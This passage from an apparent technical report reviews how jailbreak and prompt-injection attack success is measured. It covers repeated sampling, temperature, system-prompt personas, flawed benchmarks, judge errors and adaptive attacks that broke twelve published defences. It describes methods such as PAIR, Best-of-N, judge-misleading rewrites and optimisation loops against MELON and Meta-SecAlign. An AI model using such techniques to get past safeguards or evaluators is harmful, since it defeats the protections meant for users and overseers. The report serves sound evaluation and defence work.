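The formula applies to each request separately. Applying it to the average success rate gives too high an answer when some requests are much harder than others, because extra attempts add little on requests that almost always fail or almost always succeed. VentureBeat reported that automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. Applying the formula to 4.7% gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The attacks adapted between attempts, so the attempts were not independent, but the slow rise suggests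 that some targets were far more resistant than others. Testers therefore have to measure success at each number of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

Differences between requests also explain how a higher temperature can raise the success rate over many attempts while barely changing it for a single attempt. Huang and colleagues claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 requests, drawing 49 replies to each request under every setting. For Llama 2 (13B), the success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

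To see how both can be true, imagine that at a low temperature 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while at a high temperature each request succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate for a single reply is 20% in both cases. With 49 replies per request, however, at least one reply succeeds for 20% of requests in the first case and for practically all of them in the second. The measured change was less extreme but went in this direction. The higher temperature made success less likely on many requests but gave others a small chance where they had none before.

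### Repeating the request without an attack

If extra attempts raise any success rate, an attack that uses many attempts has to succeed more often than repeating the unmodified request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Chu and colleagues had allowed about 50 attempts per request for each jailbreak but had tried each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 (7B), one of the safest models they tested, the unmodified requests had succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%.

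When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one reply succeeded on 83% of requests. Most of the other published jailbreaks had scored below 60% on the same model. The 83% and 88% came from different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Much of an attack's apparent effectiveness may therefore come from the number of attempts.

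A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high and can produce incoherent text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 (7B) without any attack. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judging methods. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% under a method that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the replies that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent.

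The gap between 100% and 50% comes from the success criteria, since both scoring methods were applied to replies to the same requests. Even the lower figures show that a single refusal is weak evidence. If each reply to a request has a 0.7% chance of being a success, there is about an even chance of at least one success in 100 replies. A test with one reply to each of 50 such requests would record no successes about 70% of the time.

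### Whether the requests are harmful

A benchmark can also give a high ASR because its requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that model providers' policies restrict. The unmodified requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, including adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

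They compared the ten requests on political activities with the text of OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so. For both acceptable requests, Llama 3 asked the user for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. That conclusion does not follow if most of the successes did not clearly break the policy.

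The 83% for plain repetition and the 88% for the best jailbreak come from the same 160 requests, so both probably include answers that providers allow. This makes them weaker evidence about the safety of Llama 2. It matters less for comparing repetition with jailbreaks, because both methods had the same advantage.

Test requests can also be too obviously harmful. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on blunt phrases such as "without getting caught", which they think real attackers seldom use. That is plausible for skilled attackers, but less so for casual ones. When they removed the blunt wording while aiming to keep the intent, the average attack success rate rose to 87.54% on AdvBench and 79.10% on HarmBench. Low attack success rates on the original requests may therefore be mainly due to models recognising suspicious vocabulary.

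AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, with more than 45% of its 520 requests nearly identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold. Repetition gives some topics extra weight and makes a sample look more informative than it is. If the 520 requests amounted to only 104 distinct ones, the 95% margin of error around an ASR of 50% would be about 10 percentage points instead of 4. Nguyen and colleagues avoided some of this repetition by using a 50-request subset from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates. Later benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, took material from AdvBench and HarmBench, so they may share their faults.

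### How much the setup matters

Even with sound requests and a fixed judge, an attack has settings of its own. PAIR, for example, needs instructions for the model that rewords the request and a limit on the number of rounds. Papers usually report the settings that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two more figures to describe the whole range of settings. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

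VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where the mean covers all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting does equally well and close to 1 if only one setting works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

The tests covered nine combinations of settings for PAIR and 36 for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code. All the tests used the same 100 HarmBench requests and the same judge.

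| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Union Coverage exceeds the success rate of the best single setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. A developer who saw only bijection learning's 17% success rate against Llama 3.1 would not know that an attacker who tried all 36 settings could succeed on 43% of requests.

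Part of that gap may come from repetition, since the comparison is again between different numbers of attempts. The 17% figure is for one setting per request, and the 43% figure is for 36. If the attack or the model involves chance, running the best setting 36 times would also break more requests than running it once. Those repeated runs would be the right baseline for testing whether different settings expose different weaknesses. The union is useful either way to a defender who wants to know the total exposure, as long as the report gives the number of attempts.

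VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the tester includes. In the bijection test on Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving those out would lower VSM from 0.80 to 0.66 without changing the best result or the union. An attacker would soon abandon the useless settings, so a high VSM is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. When VSM is high, though, other researchers may get a much lower ASR if they run the attack with different settings.

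Changing how many replies each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places the request inside a story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. They tested both on Vicuna, using the stricter judge. In the main test, DeepInception had one reply per request and a success rate of 32%, while rewriting had up to 25 replies from five separate searches and a success rate of 64%. The researchers then allowed each attack at most five replies, which limited rewriting to a single search. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

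With 50 requests, each of these figures has a 95% margin of error of 10 to 13 points, so the reversal is too large to be explained by the sample of requests alone. The second test still does not show which attack is better, because it changed both the number of replies and the number of searches, and rewriting uses additional computation to produce and check its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete runs or claim statistical significance. It is sensible to report each attack at several budgets.

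The choice of judge had an even larger effect in the same study. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of eight attacks, 96.0%, when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Under the stricter judge, its rate fell to 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. In a sample of 50 replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. The next section covers how often judges make such errors and how to correct for them.

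The target model has settings too. Most benchmarks test it without a system prompt, although deployed products usually have one. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated attack prompts against seven open models in their default state, then sent the same prompts to the same models after adding one of five system prompts, each describing a personality. None of the system prompts mentioned safety, and without an attack the models refused every harmful request in every state.

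The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 (7B) rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. But the success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 54% in the default state to 2% under one of the personalities tested. With 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, success rates on Llama 2 (13B) ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with a default of 14%. The highest rate came from a prompt asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor.

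For 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher ASR than the default. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the six states differed only by chance, another state would still beat the default in five out of six pairs, or about 17 or 18 of the 21. The sizes of the shifts are more convincing, since ASRs of 2% and 58% mean 1 and 29 successes on the same 50 requests, and the models ran at a temperature of zero.

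Models with similar attack success rates in a standard test can also differ in how much those rates change with the system prompt. In the default setting, one attack succeeded 88% of the time against Llama 3 (8B) and 90% against Llama 3.1 (8B). With the five personalities, its success rate ranged from 72% to 84% against Llama 3 and from 38% to 86% against Llama 3.1. No benchmark can cover every system prompt, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the personalities they tested are not a representative sample. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing a product with the system prompt it will use.

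All three sensitivity studies used small open models, so the effects may differ in size on current commercial systems. The arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies, because it does not depend on the model.

### What fixed tests are still good for

A fixed test is well suited to catching regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. If the requests, attacks, settings and judge all stay the same, a rise in ASR beyond sampling noise points to a change in the model. For example, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked.

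Fixed tests also take little computation, which makes them useful for screening defences. Running 400 stored attacks once takes 400 replies, whereas GCG can need hundreds of optimisation steps for a single request. If a defence fails against stored attacks, evaluators can tell it is weak without running a more demanding test. But passing gives little evidence about how the defence handles attacks outside the set.

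The attacks in a fixed test set do not react to the defence. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which tests a jailbreak detector on JailbreakBench with fixed attack templates, warns that such results do not guarantee robustness against attackers who adapt. Public requests and attacks can also end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. The model may then refuse the familiar examples without getting better at recognising new ones.

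Test sets built from attacks that broke older models also favour newer models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of 10,000 possible attacks. On a benchmark built from the 1,000 attacks that broke the older model, that model will fail every time and the newer one about 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still exaggerates each new model's improvement.

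OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its report on GPT-6 Astra. Its fixed jailbreak test uses prompts that attack programs wrote to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are therefore expected. To partly address this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that supplied none of Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra did more than memorise one attacker's style, but those prompts were also written to attack earlier models.

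The same report gives a prompt-injection result on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks and the number of attempts were the same, the two figures are much easier to compare than most. How strongly they count as evidence for Astra depends on which models the attacks were originally written to defeat. OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that changed their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful over *n* attempts only if it withstood all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the fixed tests provide.

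## How attack success is judged

The success rates in the previous section all depend on a judge, and some changed greatly when the judge changed. No judge is perfect, but a tester who knows how often a judge counts failed attacks as successes, and how often it misses successful ones, can often correct the measured success rate.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every reply without one as a success. According to Schwinn and colleagues, early tests of language models used either this method or human labels, while later ones mostly use language models as judges. Phrase matching takes almost no compute, but it counts gibberish, off-topic text and harmless advice as successes. It also misses replies that open with a refusal and then comply.

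A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled replies. The one released with HarmBench is widely used. Alternatively, a tester can give a general-purpose model a rubric and ask it to mark each reply.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested both kinds of judge on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The labellers counted about 45% of the replies as successful attacks. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have reported for the same replies.

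| Judge | Share of real successes caught | Share of flagged replies that were real successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a rubric | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with a rubric | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many replies, while the general-purpose models missed many they should have flagged. The comparison favours the classifier because HarmBench's developers built this set of replies to validate it. The three general-purpose models are small and Gao did not tune their rubric, so a stronger model with a better rubric could do much better.

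Human labels are the usual standard for checking automated judges, but they have limits. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that it takes considerable expertise to tell whether, for example, a bomb design is any good. Experts are also too slow and expensive to mark the thousands of replies in a typical test.

### How errors bias the success rate

Let *a* be the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that a perfect judge would count as successes. A real judge has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that it flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of all other replies that it flags by mistake. Real successes contribute TPR × *a* to the reported rate and the other replies contribute FPR × (1 − *a*), so

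expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attacks actually break half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. For the second, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The first system looks much less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy combines the two kinds of error.

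Judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often marked Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe answer as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack. Attacks that append nonsense strings may lead a model to respond with nonsense, which some judges flag as harmful.

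If no attack ever succeeds, the expected ASR equals the FPR. A judge with an FPR of 0.30 would therefore report a 30% success rate against an unbreakable system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, with the crossover at

*a* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

This is 75% for the first system in the example and 40% for the second. Tests of strong defences usually fall below the crossover, where false positives cause most of the error.

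False positives also accumulate when a tester counts a request as broken if any of several replies is a success. With an FPR of 2% and 50 independent replies, the judge has a 64% chance of flagging at least one reply by mistake. Such mistakes can make the upper bound on robustness too low. Missed successes can make it too high, so that a weak defence looks strong. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the measured success rate would have been 3% on replies for which human judgements gave 45%.

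### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. For the two systems in the example, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50.

To use the correction, testers need to estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of replies labelled by people. The sample should come from the same system and attack as the test. For example, correcting the second system's 0.46 with the first system's error rates gives 0.27, which would widen the apparent gap between two equally robust systems from 14 points to 23.

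The correction also magnifies errors in the measured rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as *J* = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Since the formula divides by *J*, an error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points when *J* is 0.6 and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/*J*².

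Fiedler tested the correction on exam questions rather than jailbreaks. In biology, two judges had *J* values of 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could rank the worse model first with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between models.

A confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose a tester has 400 replies from the second system, and people have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures to calibrate the judge. The formula Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% plus or minus 12 points. Ignoring the judge's errors gives a narrower interval, 46% plus or minus 5 points, but centres it on the wrong value. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the calibration uncertainty comes from the FPR, so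 the tester should devote more of the labelling to failed attacks.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much: multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% from human labels. But the correction doesn't account for successes the judge misses. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the rate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate.

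Precision also depends on the true success rate, so a tester cannot assume that the precision measured in one test will hold in another. If the HarmBench classifier kept the same TPR and FPR on a system with a true success rate of 5%, its precision would fall from 83.5% to about 24%.

### FAR.AI's validation of its graders

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually detailed check of an automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They used three graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini and giving scores from 0 to 1. The first scores how fully a reply complies, the second whether it addresses the original request, and the third how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. An attack counts as a success if the first two scores are at least 0.75 and the third is at least 0.5.

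Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who test models by attacking them, labelled 600 replies. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split about equally between replies the graders had flagged and replies they had not. The other 200 were chosen at random from the replies of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two models that attacks had rarely broken. A second person labelled a fifth of the 600. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa measures how far the labellers agreed with each other, not how well the graders did.

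At first, the graders appeared to have marked 2.9% of failed attacks as successful and missed 28.5% of successful ones. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 replies on which the graders and the human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. Against the revised labels, the graders were right on 89.0% of replies, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because a review limited to disagreements can only raise agreement. Some of the unreviewed labels, which matched the graders' verdicts, may also have been wrong.

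The errors varied by domain:

| Domain | False positives | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |

Each domain had only 42 to 60 real successes, so the miss rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 23% to 46% for biology and 5% to 24% for cyber.

The graders missed 24.7% of real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% against Grok 4.3. The other two models have no miss rate because the final labels contained no successful attacks on either. Labellers initially counted five successes against GPT-5.5, all missed by the graders, but the reviewers overruled all five. Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' errors do not affect comparisons between models. The similar rates for Gemini and Grok support this, but the sample cannot show how often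 the graders would miss a success against the more robust models. The final ranking also includes newer models that were not in the validation.

The misses matter because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal in a domain only if it succeeds on at least 75% of requests. At the overall error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured rate of about 69% and would not qualify. To reach a measured rate of 75%, it would need a true rate of (0.75 − 0.023)/(0.764 − 0.023), or 98%.

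The 98% figure is uncertain because the overall error rates come from a sample balanced by the graders' verdicts. In this sample, about 28% of the unflagged replies from Grok and Gemini were real successes. If the same share applied to the 25% of replies the graders did not flag, the true rate would be about 80%. Under both calculations, the graders appear to understate success, but measuring by how much would require human labels for that jailbreak's replies.

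### Judging replies produced under attack

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which replies it marks. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of replies in Gao's test. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured 83% on a different set. In a small study for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, it scored 82%, the highest of four judges. But Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found accuracy as low as 45% on replies from Llama 3.1 (8B).

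For that study, the researchers attacked four open models with five methods, including sending unmodified requests repeatedly. They kept the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. Four other judges then classified a selection containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

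The selection explains part of this poor result. It left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the only harmless replies it included were ones that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Accuracy on all replies would be higher. But a reported success rate counts the flagged replies, and people rated only about 22% of those as harmful.

Some attacks also select for the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction cannot account for missed successes, because nobody labelled the replies the judge did not flag.

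Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. All four date from 2024 or earlier. FAR.AI's graders, which use a newer model and a separate list of harmful details for each request, did much better, and 96% of the replies they flagged were real successes. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer graders.

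Writing style can also mislead a judge. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 replies as stories while keeping their content. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with every original label, but the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. A jailbreak that asks for a story could therefore seem less effective than it is. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies after the rewrite but flagged more harmless ones. Text designed to mislead the judge had a larger effect. In one test, it caused a judge that normally missed 2% of harmful replies to miss all of them.

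### Whether a successful reply is useful

Even a correctly flagged reply may be of little use to the attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites studies in which jailbroken models gave false instructions that sounded harmful. Its own labellers ignored accuracy and counted broken code as a success if the model had tried to comply. FAR.AI's labellers required specific detail, but they were not subject experts and did not check whether the detail was correct.

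Nikolić and colleagues found a way to measure usefulness without judging dangerous content. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked these against the known solutions. They define the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy,

where the baseline is the same model before it was made to refuse, and the second accuracy counts only questions that it answered.

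Of the eight jailbreaks tested, one that fills the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, which rewords the request, had a tax (the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost) of up to 91% on school mathematics against Llama 3.1 (70B). The model normally solved 94% of these problems, so a 91% tax leaves it solving about 8%. A jailbreak's success rate had no clear link to its tax. The tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the smaller versions.

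In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found, by contrast, that stronger models lose less of their accuracy when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. This is partly because most of the jailbreaks hide the request in a code, which stronger models are better at decoding. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under an automated attack that had proved very effective against Anthropic's filters.

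The two studies did not test the same attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, which leave the question itself intact, and did not include PAIR, which rewords it. Their results show that a capable model can lose very little accuracy under some jailbreaks, and an attacker is free to choose one of these. The results do not show that rewording attacks no longer reduce accuracy.

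The tax still varies by task. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. All the models came from one company, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for real misuse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. This is sensible, since a developer who overestimates the tax will underestimate the danger.

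### Safe partial answers

The opposite mistake is to count a safe answer as a successful attack. Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model replies with the symptoms of poisoning and advice to call a vet. The reply contains no refusal phrase and discusses the topic in detail, so a crude judge will count it as a successful attack.

FAR.AI's graders reduce this error by separating harmful from harmless details and counting only the harmful ones. FAR.AI also told its labellers not to count a reply that opens with "Sure, here's how" but never provides the harmful content. Harmful details are harder to separate from harmless ones in chemistry, where the graders had their highest false-positive rate. Experts who reviewed the chemistry and explosives requests sometimes disagreed about whether a request was clearly harmful, because legitimate industrial and safety work uses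 similar information.

Judges that count safe partial answers as successful attacks favour defences that refuse everything. Suppose attacks truly succeed 5% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge catches 90% of those successes. One system refuses bluntly, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe replies. The other answers the harmless part of each request, and the judge wrongly flags 20%. The reported success rates would be about 6% and 24%, so a developer who relied on them would choose the less helpful system for no gain in safety. A stricter threshold for harmful content would narrow the gap, but it could miss a short reply that supplies the one detail an attacker lacked.

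## Tests with attacks adapted to the defence

Once a developer releases a defence, attackers study it, try attacks against it and change the ones that fail. An adaptive attack imitates this process. Surviving one is better evidence of robustness than surviving stored attacks, but how much better depends on the quality of the adaptive attack.

### Why the tester assumes an informed attacker

Testers follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a secret design protects a system only until someone leaks it or works it out. Schwinn and colleagues warn that once that happens, the robustness of the whole system is at risk. If the attacker in a test does not know the design, the result partly measures how well the developer has kept it secret.

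In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about a defence helps an attack on MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably come from instructions hidden in the material it read. An automated attack with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against one model. When the researchers gave the attacker a full description of the defence, the attack's success rate rose to 95%.

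### The loop behind most adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues describe these attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, runs them against the defended system and scores the results, selects the promising inputs, and uses them to update how it produces the next batch.

Scoring is the hardest step to get right. If the attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeded, it can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure, and the loop becomes little better than random guessing. In one version, a separate model therefore rated every attempt from 1 to 10. But scores can mislead. In one test, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repetition, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

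The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks calculate which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. In search-based attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the best earlier attempts, in this study with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth family consists of attacks written by people recruited through an online competition.

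### Twelve defences retested

A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind examined 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or repeated instructions in the prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | 98% |
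| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | bypassed in every case |

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues contrast the figure of more than 95% with success rates as low as 1% for the stored attacks in AgentDojo. That contrast is the most striking in the paper, but it depends on the model behind the defence. Their detailed results for Spotlighting, on 80 AgentDojo cases, are less uniform:

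| Model | Stored attack, undefended | Stored attack, Spotlighting | Adapted attack, undefended | Adapted attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign (70B) | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini and Llama, even the stored attack showed that Spotlighting did little. The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without Spotlighting, so it could not measure the defence's effect there. The adapted attack revealed a difference on that model, in Spotlighting's favour. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the results on three of these four models. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not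 test this.

The researchers warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they largely followed each original paper's test procedure and picked whichever attack they thought most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is a better defence than StruQ. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and a version that blocked less might also stop fewer attacks. The study left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the plan before the model reads any outside material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases.

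More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares one run of the search with as many as several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The organisers did not tell participants which defences they faced, so people adapted to what they observed and not to a known design. (The section on expert red teams covers other competitions.)

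Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They regard resistance to automated attacks as necessary but insufficient, because a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They don't want developers to use their particular attacks as a training target. Instead, they advise developers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, since they know its weak points best, and then to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

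### Replies and later defences

*SecPO* (2026), by Chen, Peng and colleagues, acknowledges that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. The team includes people who worked on StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper attributes the failure to two features of Meta-SecAlign's training. A penalty kept the model close to its undefended version even on inputs containing an injection, where the undefended version behaves badly, and the simulated attacks used in training were weak.

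Their new method changes both. It trains the model to respond to a document containing an injection as the undefended model would respond to the same document without it. It also generates strong attacks during training, with up to 240 attempts per example. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that, for image classifiers, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when developers optimised the attacks inside the training loop.

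The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with 800 attempts per task, had a success rate of 8.8% against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest rate under any of three adaptive attacks was 13.3% for the new model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The gap is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the defence's own developers ran the tests, and their main threat model excludes attackers who can use the model's parameters.

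Adaptive attacks can differ greatly in strength. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same university, tested Meta-SecAlign's training method on a 27-billion-parameter model. A set of stored attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples, and an attack labelled "basic adaptive" on only 5.5%. PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model for each target, succeeded on 94.0% within ten attempts. A developer who ran only the basic attack could truthfully report an adaptive test with a success rate below 6%.

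PISmith also revealed a difference between two defences that had performed similarly against a stored attack. AgentDojo's strongest stored attack succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% against the new *SecOPD* defence. On a different set of tasks, PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that GCG in its usual form never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but a version tuned to the defence soon did.

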